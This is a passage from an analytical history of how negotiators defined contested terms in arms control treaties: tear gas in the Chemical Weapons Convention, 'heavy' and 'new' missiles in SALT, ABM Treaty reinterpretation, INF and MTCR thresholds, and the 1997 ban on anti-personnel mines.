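These chemicals posed a problem for the new treaty because police forces and farmers use them every day. Defining tear gas as a chemical weapon without any exception would have stopped the police from using it, but removing it from the definition altogether, as the American draft of 1984 did, would have let armies use it too. Australia's draft of March 1992 took the same approach, exempting three named irritants.

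The American side argued that a ban on irritants such as tear gas would be unrealistic while so many countries held stocks, and that irritants could sometimes reduce casualties. Opponents replied that armies mostly used tear gas to make other weapons deadlier, by driving people out of shelter and into gunfire. They also feared that using tear gas would lead to the use of worse chemicals. The history of the Vietnam War supports the first objection. The second was a prediction, but a plausible one, because soldiers under attack can't easily tell which gas is being used.

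Von Wagner gave a further reason in his note for the Conference on Disarmament. If armies could develop irritants into a new generation of "non-lethal" weapons, nobody could reliably distinguish "real" chemical warfare units from "non-lethal" ones. Delegations came near to consensus only in the last week of the negotiations. Their solution drew on another paper of 4 June 1992, from twelve delegations. It had several parts:

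1. Article I contains a separate promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare".
2. Article II permits law enforcement, including domestic riot control.
3. Article II defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects, which disappear shortly after exposure ends.
4. Governments must declare which chemicals they hold for riot control. Some delegations opposed any declaration, while others wanted toxicity data and details of the munitions. The final text requires the name, structural formula and registry number of each chemical.

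The rule on tear gas is the clearest case in the Chemical Weapons Convention of negotiators settling a term by compromise. The positions had been far apart for years. Opponents of tear gas in war got an explicit ban on using it there, and governments kept the right to use it for policing.

A 1986 proposal would have banned herbicides "as a method of warfare", but the final treaty imposed such a ban only on riot control agents. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the CWC, explains that the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical covers harm to humans and animals, so it leaves out chemicals that harm only plants. The preamble only recognises that "pertinent agreements" and principles of international law already prohibit herbicides as a method of warfare. Because it does not identify the agreements, governments that disagreed about what existing law prohibited could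 accept the same sentence.

### Two phrases without a definition

The compromise depends on the difference between warfare and law enforcement, and the treaty defines neither. A soldier who uses tear gas to free hostages during a war could plausibly be doing either. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it required the president to keep the 1975 order. Arms Control Law points out that this requirement prevents any change to US policy. In practice, the requirement works much like a unilateral statement on the meaning of "method of warfare".

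The wording on police use also became looser between 1989 and 1992. The word "domestic" applied to law enforcement as a whole in the rolling text, but it applies only to riot control in the final text. This leaves room to argue that law enforcement includes operations abroad, such as those by peacekeepers or an occupying army. The change fits the American wish to keep tear gas for prison camps and rescues, but von Wagner's note contains no explanation of it, so the motive is uncertain.

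There was also disagreement about whether the special rules for riot control agents replace the general definition. If they do, a government could stockpile tear gas shells for artillery as long as it never used them in war. In a 1994 editorial, the Harvard Sussex Program argued that the separate ban on using these agents in war adds emphasis for historical reasons and does not limit the purpose criterion. Tear gas causes temporary incapacitation, so it is a toxic chemical like any other, and a government may hold it only in types and quantities that suit a permitted purpose.

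The text supports this second reading, since nothing in Article II exempts riot control agents from the definition of a toxic chemical. This reading also has practical consequences. Omega Research Foundation's *Chinese riot control agent means of delivery* describes Chinese companies promoting mortar projectiles, automatic grenade launchers and drones that spread irritants. Some of this equipment seems inherently unsuitable for police work, and a government that bought tear gas mortar rounds would have difficulty justifying them as crowd control equipment.

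For a long time the parties did little to settle these questions. IDSA (2018), an Indian defence institute, noted that none of the OPCW's policymaking bodies had addressed the scope of "law enforcement", and that governments had not publicly raised concerns in those bodies about police misuse of riot control agents.

### The schedules change in 2019

The negotiators made the schedules easier to change than Article II. Bernauer reports that in 1989 they still disagreed about whether an amendment could bind a party that had not accepted it. The final treaty has a simplified procedure for technical changes to the schedules, and a change approved under it binds every party at the same time.

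The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after an attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attacker used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed, against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was not in any schedule, but it was still a chemical weapon under Article II because it was intended for murder.

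The schedules did not require states to declare such agents or open any production of them to routine inspection. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia proposed additions of its own, including another nerve agent and a group of carbamates, poisons that disrupt the nervous system in a similar way. The treaty's parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

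Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent structurally similar to the newly listed chemicals. The agent was not on the list, but the purpose criterion covered it too.

### The 2021 decision on chemicals that act on the brain

Law enforcement was harder to settle because it concerned the scope of the ban itself. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol based on fentanyl, a powerful anaesthetic. It made the hostage-takers unconscious, but more than 120 hostages died. Fentanyl acts on the central nervous system, and its effects can last long after exposure, so it does not fit the definition of a riot control agent. Whether Russia's action was legal depended on whether "law enforcement" permits toxic chemicals other than riot control agents.

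The phrase "including domestic riot control" gives some support to the view that law enforcement can include using chemicals that make people unconscious. It implies that law enforcement is a wider category than riot control, and a state that executes prisoners by lethal injection already uses toxic chemicals to enforce its law. The argument against this view is that the type of chemical must still suit the purpose. A dose that makes one person unconscious can kill another, and nobody can control how much each person breathes in a crowded theatre.

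In December 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia voted against it.

The decision interprets Article II without amending it, so its legal weight is open to argument. The Vienna Convention gives special force to later agreements between the parties, but ten parties rejected this decision. It covers only one group of chemicals and one way of delivering them. It also does not define law enforcement, so governments can still disagree about whether the term covers soldiers acting abroad.

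## How did missile treaties settle terms the two sides read differently?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main missile agreements alone, without having to win over dozens of other governments, and they could count or measure much of what they wanted to limit. Even so, they left important terms open, and they recorded which readings both had accepted and which only one side had put forward.

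The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited launchers for those missiles for five years. Each agreement came with a record in three parts: agreed statements, common understandings and unilateral statements. The heads of both delegations initialled the agreed statements. For the common understandings, one ambassador had usually stated an interpretation and the other had replied that his government shared it. NTI's *SALT I* reprints the record for the Interim Agreement.

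### "Strategic"

The Soviet delegation wanted "strategic" to cover any weapon that could reach the other country's territory. That definition would have counted an American fighter-bomber in West Germany but not a Soviet missile aimed at West Germany, because the missile could not reach the United States. The American delegation wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range. It argued that American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, which diplomats called forward-based systems, were there to protect allies against those Soviet missiles.

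The two arsenals were very different, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* points out, so either definition of "strategic" would have favoured one side. Both definitions fit the observation in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments often use arms control to gain an advantage, for instance by proposing equal limits on a technology that mainly helps the other side.

The 1972 Interim Agreement avoided the general question. An agreed statement covered land-based launchers for missiles that could fly further than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The agreement did not limit aircraft. On 17 May, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that if America's NATO allies acquired more missile submarines, the Soviet Union could build more too. His American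 counterpart, Gerard Smith, rejected this a week later. Both men repeated their positions on 26 May, the day the agreement was signed.

In November 1974 the American and Soviet leaders met at Vladivostok and set an equal ceiling of 2,400 on long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Soviet Union dropped its demand to count forward-based aircraft. The two sides then disagreed over whether the ceiling covered cruise missiles and the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that some American officials thought could reach the United States (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

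SALT II, which the two governments signed in June 1979, settled the matter with a number and a list. The treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), repeated the 1972 formula for land-based missiles and gave the distance as 5,500 kilometres. It listed the existing heavy bombers, two types on each side, and left out the Backfire. Instead, Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter written assurances that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range or build it any faster.

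The negotiators replaced a general definition of "strategic" with specific ones, and each side excluded the aircraft it most wanted to protect. The Backfire still caused a compliance dispute in 1985, when the Reagan administration questioned whether the bomber's production rate and Soviet deployments of it in the Arctic were consistent with Brezhnev's assurances. The range threshold also left a gap. The Soviet SS-20 missile, with a range of 5,000 kilometres, fell just below it, and its deployment led NATO to plan new missiles of its own in Europe. When talks on those weapons opened in 1981, the Soviet side again asked to count nuclear-capable aircraft, along with British and French forces.

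### "Heavy"

American planners worried about the largest Soviet missiles because a single one could carry many warheads and threaten even hardened silos. Article II of the Interim Agreement forbade both sides to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "light" or "heavy".

On the day of signature, the American delegation said it regretted that the Soviet side had not been willing to agree on a definition of a heavy intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). It then gave its own definition, a missile with a volume "significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". Under the usual rules of interpretation, this statement did not bind the Soviet Union, which had not accepted it.

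The Soviet Union later replaced many of its SS-11 missiles, the largest light type in 1972, with the much bigger SS-19. American critics called this a violation. It went against the American statement, but the Soviet delegation had rejected that reading before anyone signed. Leaving the term open still did damage, because it gave opponents of arms control in Washington a lasting example of a failed limit.

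The SALT II negotiators took several years to close the gap. An American paper accompanying a draft of November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the definition of a heavy missile among the unresolved issues. The final treaty used both launch-weight, which is the weight of the fully loaded missile, and throw-weight, which is the weight of its warheads, the devices that release and aim them, and any decoys. A missile was heavy if either figure exceeded that of the heaviest light missile deployed by either side in June 1979. A list that Law Insider reproduces names that missile as the SS-19. The definition gave the United States a limit it could measure while classing the disputed Soviet missile as light.

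The negotiators also turned a vague limit on silo size into a usable one. In 1972 they had agreed not to increase silo dimensions "significantly", and a common understanding set the limit at 10 to 15 percent. But the effect on volume depended on which dimensions changed. A silo's volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter, so widening a silo by 15 percent adds about 32 percent to its volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32). Deepening it by 15 percent as well brings the total increase to about 52 percent. SALT II capped the increase in volume at 32 percent, the same as for widening alone, and let each side choose how to divide it between depth and diameter.

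### What counted as a new missile

SALT II allowed each country only one new type of ICBM. Without a definition of "new", a government could have called any replacement an improved version of an old missile. Under an agreed statement, a missile was new if it differed from those tested by 1 May 1979 in the number of its stages, the type of propellant in any stage, or any of four measurements. A common understanding added that a measurement had to differ by more than five percent.

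Suppose an army modifies an existing missile without changing its stages or propellant. The figures here are invented.

| Measurement | Old missile | Range within five percent | Modified missile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.0 m | 19.0 to 21.0 m | 20.8 m | +4% |
| Largest diameter | 2.00 m | 1.90 to 2.10 m | 2.08 m | +4% |
| Launch-weight | 80,000 kg | 76,000 to 84,000 kg | 83,200 kg | +4% |
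| Throw-weight | 2,000 kg | 1,900 to 2,100 kg | 2,120 kg | +6% |

The modified missile counts as a new type because one measurement over the limit is enough. If the designers cut the throw-weight to 2,080 kilograms, it counts as the old type again. A missile five percent longer and five percent wider has almost 16 percent more volume, but it would still count as the old type if its weights stayed within the limits. The treaty also made exceptions for lighter versions, such as one that carried fewer warheads.

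Engineers change a missile's design while they test it, so a further rule applied to the one permitted new missile. Its measurements became fixed only at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. Later versions had to stay within five percent of those measurements.

### What became of the 1972 statements

The delegations recorded several interpretations in 1972, including a definition of a heavy missile. The interpretations for the missile defence treaty are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

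| Subject | Who accepted the reading in 1972 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| How much larger a silo could become | Both sides | SALT II replaced it with a limit on volume |
| What made a missile heavy | The United States only | The Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, and SALT II supplied a definition |
| Whether deploying mobile ICBM launchers would be inconsistent with the Interim Agreement's aims | The United States only | SALT II provided for counting them after a temporary protocol expired |
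| Whether growth in allied submarine fleets justified more Soviet submarines | The Soviet Union only | SALT II limited the two countries' own forces |
| What it meant to test equipment "in an ABM mode" | The United States only | The two sides recorded an agreed statement on the subject in 1978 |

A state could therefore use a unilateral statement as its opening position in the next round of talks, but the statement gave it no legal protection in the meantime.

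### Missile defences based on new principles

The ABM Treaty limited each side to two small defensive sites, later reduced to one. Three passages decided how far it applied to technology that did not exist in 1972. They are in the treaty itself, which the Federation of American Scientists reprints, and in the agreed statements:

- Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
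- Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.
- Agreed Statement D dealt with future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. If anyone created one that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two sides would discuss specific limits and try to agree on them.

For thirteen years American governments held that Article V banned testing laser weapons in space. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was researching space-based defences, announced that a broader reading was legally justified. Under this reading, Article II covered only the three kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, and lasers fell under Agreed Statement D alone. The United States could therefore develop and test lasers in space, and would have to discuss limits only before deploying them.

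Supporters of the broad reading reasonably argued that if Article II already covered lasers, the negotiators would not have needed Agreed Statement D, a separate statement about new technology. But the narrow reading also explains why they needed it. Article III let each side deploy certain numbers of launchers, interceptors and radars at fixed sites, but nobody in 1972 could say how many lasers would be equivalent. Agreed Statement D kept fixed, land-based lasers out of service until the two sides had worked that out. It did not loosen Article V's ban on space-based systems.

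The wording of Article II also favours the narrow reading. The word "currently" implies that the list of equipment could change while the definition stayed the same. The State Department's analysis of the treaty likewise defined the systems by their function and then described what they currently consisted of. The broad reading would also, oddly, make it illegal to test an ordinary rocket interceptor in space but legal to test a space laser.

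The administration relied heavily on the classified negotiating record to argue that Soviet negotiators had never accepted a ban on new technology, so the United States was not bound by one either. The Senate had not seen that record when it approved the treaty in 1972. As The New York Review of Books explained, if a president and the Senate accept different meanings, it is unclear whether they have jointly agreed to anything. In 1987 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the new reading and warned that the administration's theory had cast a "dark shadow" over future treaties, according to Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded 'Star Wars' testing*.

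The administration said it would keep its programme within the narrow reading for the time being, and Congress restricted money for tests that went further. The dispute still complicated other talks. In December 1987 both governments accepted summit language about the ABM Treaty while still disagreeing about which tests the treaty allowed. In April 1988 the Soviet side suggested reusing that language in a new agreement, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1988). Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the key was "a meeting of the minds" on what any agreed words meant. The treaty survived the dispute, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

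### Drawing a line by speed and range

The ABM Treaty also left the line between missile defence and ordinary air defence unclear. Article VI prohibited giving other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, but it did not specify the speed or range at which a target counted as strategic. This second gap mattered more in the 1990s, when the United States was developing defences against shorter-range missiles and Russia feared that the United States might use them against Russian strategic forces.

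Moscow had already become more flexible. In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to discuss an American proposal for non-nuclear defences. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes this as the first time the Soviet Union agreed to discuss a system that would violate the treaty. In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the elements of a compromise (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the detailed texts that September.

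Under the resulting scheme, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second were exempt from the treaty's limits, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on targets applied to faster interceptors, which neither side could base in space. But each country would decide for itself whether a faster system complied with the treaty.

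So a country could deploy an interceptor that flew at 2.5 kilometres per second if the country had tested it only against a target with a range of 1,000 kilometres. Testing the same interceptor against a target moving at 6 kilometres per second would break the rule. An interceptor that flew at 4.5 kilometres per second would remain in dispute even if the country tested it only against slow targets.

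The drafters closed some loopholes. A common understanding attached to the first agreed statement treated every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 kilometres per second, so that no country could argue that an interceptor in orbit was slow by some measure (Federation of American Scientists, 1997). The presidents' compromise also banned space-based components built on "other physical principles" that could replace such interceptors. For shorter-range defences, this language settled the point that Washington had reopened in 1985.

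The agreement settled the easy cases but left open the faster interceptors, which concerned Russia most. It never entered into force, because the Clinton administration did not submit it to the Senate. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 although Russia was complying with it. American officials wanted to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea. A better boundary would not have satisfied them, because Article I plainly banned a defence of the whole national territory.

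### "Weapon-delivery vehicle"

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty covered a missile only if it was a "weapon-delivery vehicle", a term the treaty did not define. The State Department's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987) contains the treaty and its later notes.

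The INF negotiators took the phrase "weapon delivery" from SALT II, which had used it for cruise missiles. Under an agreed statement to SALT II, if one vehicle of a type had been tested or deployed for weapon delivery, the whole type counted as weapon-delivery vehicles. Article VII of the INF Treaty contains nearly the same rule. The treaty also copied SALT II's definition of a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it could cover in its standard design mode before running out of fuel.

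During the talks, Shultz had warned that vague language could be "mischievously interpreted" later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. After the treaty was signed, American senators raised a possible case, asking whether a laser or another device that nobody had yet built would count as a weapon if a future missile carried it. They had just spent two years arguing about new technology under the ABM Treaty, and they wanted an answer in writing.

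In an exchange of notes on 12 May 1988, the two governments agreed to define a weapon as "any warhead, mechanism or device" designed to damage or destroy a target, whether it used current or future technology. Vehicles that did not deliver weapons stayed outside the treaty. The Harvard Crimson reported that the document was meant to persuade Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, and other critics. Later that month, a second exchange gave the notes the same force as the treaty.

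Nunn's motives were probably mixed. A recollection of the ratification in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) suggests that Democrats exaggerated the treaty's flaws in an election year to take credit for fixing them. But the clarification was useful, and it was easy to obtain because neither government had a weapon that depended on the other reading. In 1985, by contrast, the American reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty had served a large programme already under way.

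The notes did not cover every problem. Russia later argued that American armed drones were banned cruise missiles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift, and a large armed drone fits that definition. The United States replied that a drone is an aircraft, not a missile, because it takes off, lands and flies again. That is closer to how people normally use the word "missile", but Russia's argument had real support in the text, and the two sides never resolved the dispute.

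### A threshold for exports

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an arrangement among governments that export missiles and missile parts. It is not a treaty, and each member makes its own decisions under shared guidelines. Seven governments announced it in April 1987: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany. They had already agreed on the central threshold in private, so governments that joined later had to accept one they had not negotiated.

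Members place their strictest controls on complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight roughly matched that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was enough to matter strategically in a small region. The word "can" matters because a missile usually flies further with a lighter load. If a manufacturer advertises a range of 280 kilometres with a tonne of explosives, an official must still ask how far the missile would fly with half a tonne. If the answer is 320 kilometres, the strictest controls apply.

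Manufacturers could also design missiles to stay just under the limits. Russia advertised an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The threshold also fitted chemical and biological weapons poorly, because they can be much lighter than a nuclear warhead, so in 1993 the members added a criterion based on purpose. They would presume against exporting any missile, whatever its range or payload, if they judged that the buyer intended to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

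Large drones caused more trouble because they could exceed the threshold, but buyers increasingly wanted them for surveillance and for strikes with small bombs. The members could not agree on a change, and in July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour less strictly. The published threshold stayed the same, but the United States, the regime's largest exporter of such drones, now applied it differently from the other members. A treaty party that did this would have been accused of breach. The regime's members, however, had kept discretion over exports from the start, which made the change easier but also weakened the common standard.

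### When the definition was clear and the facts were not

Precise wording did not end disputes about compliance. Under the ABM Treaty, each country had to place new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outwards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The dispute was about what this radar was for, not where an early-warning radar had to stand. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 313* set out American instructions from 1988 that made dismantling the radar a central aim. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

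The five percent rule also led to a dispute. The United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new missile, the SS-25, and calling it a version of the older SS-13. The Soviet government replied that the difference was within the limit. Both governments accepted the rule but disagreed about the older missile's throw-weight, on which the calculation depended. SALT II never entered into force, and in 1986 the United States stopped observing its limits, citing Soviet violations among its reasons.

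The most damaging factual dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States said Russia had tested it beyond 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the INF Treaty's ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) found little sign that Russia had acknowledged this capability. In January 2019 Russia put the maximum range at 480 kilometres and displayed what it said was the missile's container. American officials did not attend, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it on the ground.

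The two sides did not dispute the definition of range. But the treaty allowed inspections only in its first thirteen years, so after 2001 neither side had a right to inspect the other's missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

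## How did the definition of an anti-personnel mine change between 1996 and 1997?

In May 1996 the members of the CCW adopted stricter rules on landmines, known as Amended Protocol II. Sixteen months later, about 90 governments met in Oslo and adopted a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines. The two texts define these mines in almost the same words, but the later one leaves out "primarily". Austria, which drafted the treaty, had removed that word more than five months before the Oslo conference opened.

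### The trouble with "primarily"

Amended Protocol II restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them. For example, it prohibits the use of mines that a detector cannot find, and it requires armies to fence, mark and monitor areas containing mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves. Several of its strictest rules apply only to anti-personnel mines, so an army has a reason to classify a mine as another type. The version of the protocol published by the Austrian Parliament defines anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed to be exploded" by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

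The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected before the text was final. On 22 April 1996, its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, warned delegates of a "dangerous ambiguity", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting* (1996). If both a soldier and a truck could set off a mine, its owner could say it was mainly for trucks and so avoid the rules on anti-personnel mines. Sommaruga expected manufacturers to produce smaller, cheaper dual-purpose mines. He proposed deleting "primarily" and keeping the rest of the sentence.

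Other governments had a reason to keep the word "primarily". Armies often fit anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which detonate the mine when someone tries to lift or defuse it. Such a mine is partly designed to explode when a person touches it, so without that word it might count as an anti-personnel mine. When the conference adopted the protocol on 3 May, Germany read out a statement for itself and 19 other countries, including Britain and the United States. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), these governments understood "primarily" to mean only that an anti-handling device did not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine.

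The statement had more support than the unilateral statements in the missile talks, but not all the parties had accepted its interpretation. By that day, however, both parts of the later treaty's definition existed: Sommaruga's sentence without "primarily" and the German exemption for anti-handling devices.

### The edit of March 1997

Canada took the issue outside the CCW. In October 1996 it held a conference in Ottawa for governments that favoured a ban, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria circulated a first draft a few weeks later. Maslen and Herby (1998) report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that this draft kept the definition from Amended Protocol II, including "primarily". Both were in the ICRC's delegation at Oslo, so they had taken a side on the definition.

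Officials from 111 governments discussed the draft behind closed doors in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997. They were about evenly divided on the definition. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations, pressed governments to delete "primarily". Some governments that wanted to keep the wording admitted that it was ambiguous. Walkling (1997), in *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines*, reports that the strongest opposition was to the draft's inspections rather than its definition.

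Austria's second draft, issued on 14 March, deleted "primarily" and added an exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which repeated the German statement of 1996. The change looks like a trade, since the campaigners got the deletion they wanted and the governments behind the German statement got their understanding written into the treaty. Maslen and Herby attribute the change to growing support for a clearer definition in the months after Vienna. But the draft appeared only four weeks after the Vienna meeting, so Austria probably acted before most governments had settled their positions.

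A third draft followed in May, and 156 governments considered it in Brussels in June. Ethiopia welcomed the removal of "primarily". Sweden and Britain were uneasy that the same term would have different definitions in two treaties, and said they might want to return to the issue. Even so, 97 governments signed a declaration that sent the third draft to Oslo for final negotiation.

Austria made the decisive edit during the talks but between formal meetings, using wording that others had proposed a year earlier. This partly supports the claim that negotiators settle their terms as they bargain. The definition was still open when governments met in Vienna, and about half of those with a view wanted to keep the old one. By the time the Oslo conference opened, any government that wanted "primarily" back had to persuade the others to change the draft.

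### Who could vote at Oslo

The Oslo conference began on 1 September 1997. Its rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, but only governments that had formally supported the Brussels declaration, which called for a comprehensive ban, could vote. Others could attend as observers. Governments later used this process as a model for their talks on cluster munitions.

Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 participants and 32 observers. China, Russia and India did not take part as voting members. Proposals needed a two-thirds majority, so if all 90 participants had voted, a proposal would have needed 60 votes, and 31 governments could have defeated it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the United States alone could have blocked the text. The chairman, the South African diplomat Jacob Selebi, confirmed that the conference never voted, but the two-thirds rule still affected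 the outcome. African governments made up about a third of the participants, and many of their countries were heavily mined. Velin writes that by acting together they ensured that concessions to the United States could not get a two-thirds majority.

### What the conference refused

Delegations proposed at least 57 amendments in Oslo. The United States made the most important attempt to change the definition. It had anti-tank systems that scattered anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, using the smaller anti-personnel mines to stop soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. It first sought an exception for anti-personnel mines in these mixed systems.

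The United States also tried to widen the definition of an anti-handling device. The definition covered a device that was part of an anti-vehicle mine, attached to it or placed under it, and the United States wanted to add "or near". A separate anti-personnel mine lying beside an anti-tank mine would then have counted as an anti-handling device. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* says the change would have saved three American systems from the ban. Other delegations asked how close "near" meant, and one negotiator told Velin that the plan was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The objection was fair, because renaming the small mines would not have made them any less dangerous to a passer-by.

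The definition was one obstacle to American participation, but the United States also wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula. It later asked instead for a nine-year delay in applying parts of the treaty, and it withdrew from the talks on the last working day. Delegates argued informally that weakening the text to satisfy the United States would not bring in China or Russia. They may have been right, but a drawback of the strict definition was that some of the largest owners of mines stayed outside the treaty.

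Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. Delegations did not approve this, partly because they believed no such mine existed or was under development. Norway suggested clarifying the exemption for anti-vehicle mines with the phrase "including those equipped with anti-personnel mines", but the conference did not keep it.

### What the conference changed

Several governments wanted to be sure that the treaty covered improvised mines, such as a home-made bomb with a pressure plate. The CCW protocol had defined a mine as a munition "placed" on or near the ground. The final treaty text changed this to "designed to be placed", and Maslen and Herby connect the added words with the concern about improvised mines. After an Australian initiative, delegations also accepted that the ban covered devices improvised or adapted to work as anti-personnel mines.

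The negotiators rejected an amendment that would have named improvised explosive devices because they thought the definition already included them, according to the ICRC's *Views and recommendations on improvised explosive devices* (2019). The treaty's members confirmed that reading at their meetings in 2017 and 2018.

The other change concerned anti-handling devices. The draft covered a device that activates when someone tries "to tamper with the mine". Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", which would have widened the exemption, because a person can disturb a mine by stumbling over it. Norway then proposed adding "intentionally", so that the phrase read "or otherwise intentionally disturb". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (speaking for the African states) supported Norway, while Sweden supported Britain. Britain accepted "intentionally" the next day. Stephen Goose, deputy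 head of the campaign's delegation, gives a detailed account of this exchange, published by Landmine Monitor.

In Goose's account, the American proposal also produced evidence for later arguments about the treaty. The United States argued that its mixed systems were less dangerous to civilians than the anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices that the draft permitted. Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not permit such mines if an innocent act could set them off. On 8 September, Australia asked the conference to recognise a consensus that the treaty banned anti-vehicle mines that functioned as anti-personnel mines, and nobody objected. Goose advocated this reading, and the absence of objections is weaker evidence than explicit agreement, but his account gives specific dates and speakers.

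The definition of "transfer" was not in dispute, and the negotiators took it almost word for word from Amended Protocol II, which had based it on a UN arms register. They could not agree how many mines a government might keep for training deminers, so they wrote "the minimum number absolutely necessary". When the treaty was adopted, several governments said that one or two thousand would be enough, and nobody contested this. But the notes to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* give Germany's estimate as "thousands, not tens of thousands".

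### An anti-vehicle mine that a walker can set off

Some mines have a tilt rod, a thin mast that detonates the mine when something pushes it over. The rod is designed to catch the underside of a tank, but a farmer walking through long grass could also push it over. Under Amended Protocol II, a tilt-rod mine is not an anti-personnel mine, because its primary purpose is to destroy vehicles. The treaty adopted in Oslo covers any mine "designed to be exploded" by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and governments have disagreed ever since about whether that includes tilt-rod mines.

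On one reading, "designed" refers to what the designer intended. The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) quotes governments' positions. France said that the treaty excluded mines meant for vehicles, and that defining a weapon by its effects went against international law. The United Kingdom accepted that the treaty bans a mine if exploding on contact with a person is any part of its design purpose. But it denied that "designed to" meant "capable of", because in rare circumstances a person might set off almost any mine. The United Kingdom (2003) also called trying to agree on an interpretation "a fruitless search for an elusive consensus", and asked for evidence that these fuses caused humanitarian harm.

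On the other reading, whether a mine is anti-personnel depends on how it functions. The ICRC makes the fullest argument for this reading in *Intervention of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2003), delivered at a meeting of the treaty's members in Bangkok. It argued that deleting "primarily" made the designer's intention irrelevant. If intention mattered, the treaty would ban a small mine that maims a walker but permit a much larger one that kills him, which the ICRC called absurd. The ICRC did not accept that its reading was a test of effects, because a mine's sensitivity results from its design.

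The table applies each definition to four mines.

| Is it an anti-personnel mine? | Protocol of 1996 | 1997 treaty, British reading | 1997 treaty, ICRC reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mine meant to explode under both people and vehicles | Open to argument | Yes | Yes |
| An anti-vehicle mine with a tilt rod that a walker could push over | No | No | Yes |
| An anti-vehicle mine that explodes when a soldier tries to lift it | No | No | No |
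| An anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device so sensitive that a passer-by could set it off | No | No | Yes |

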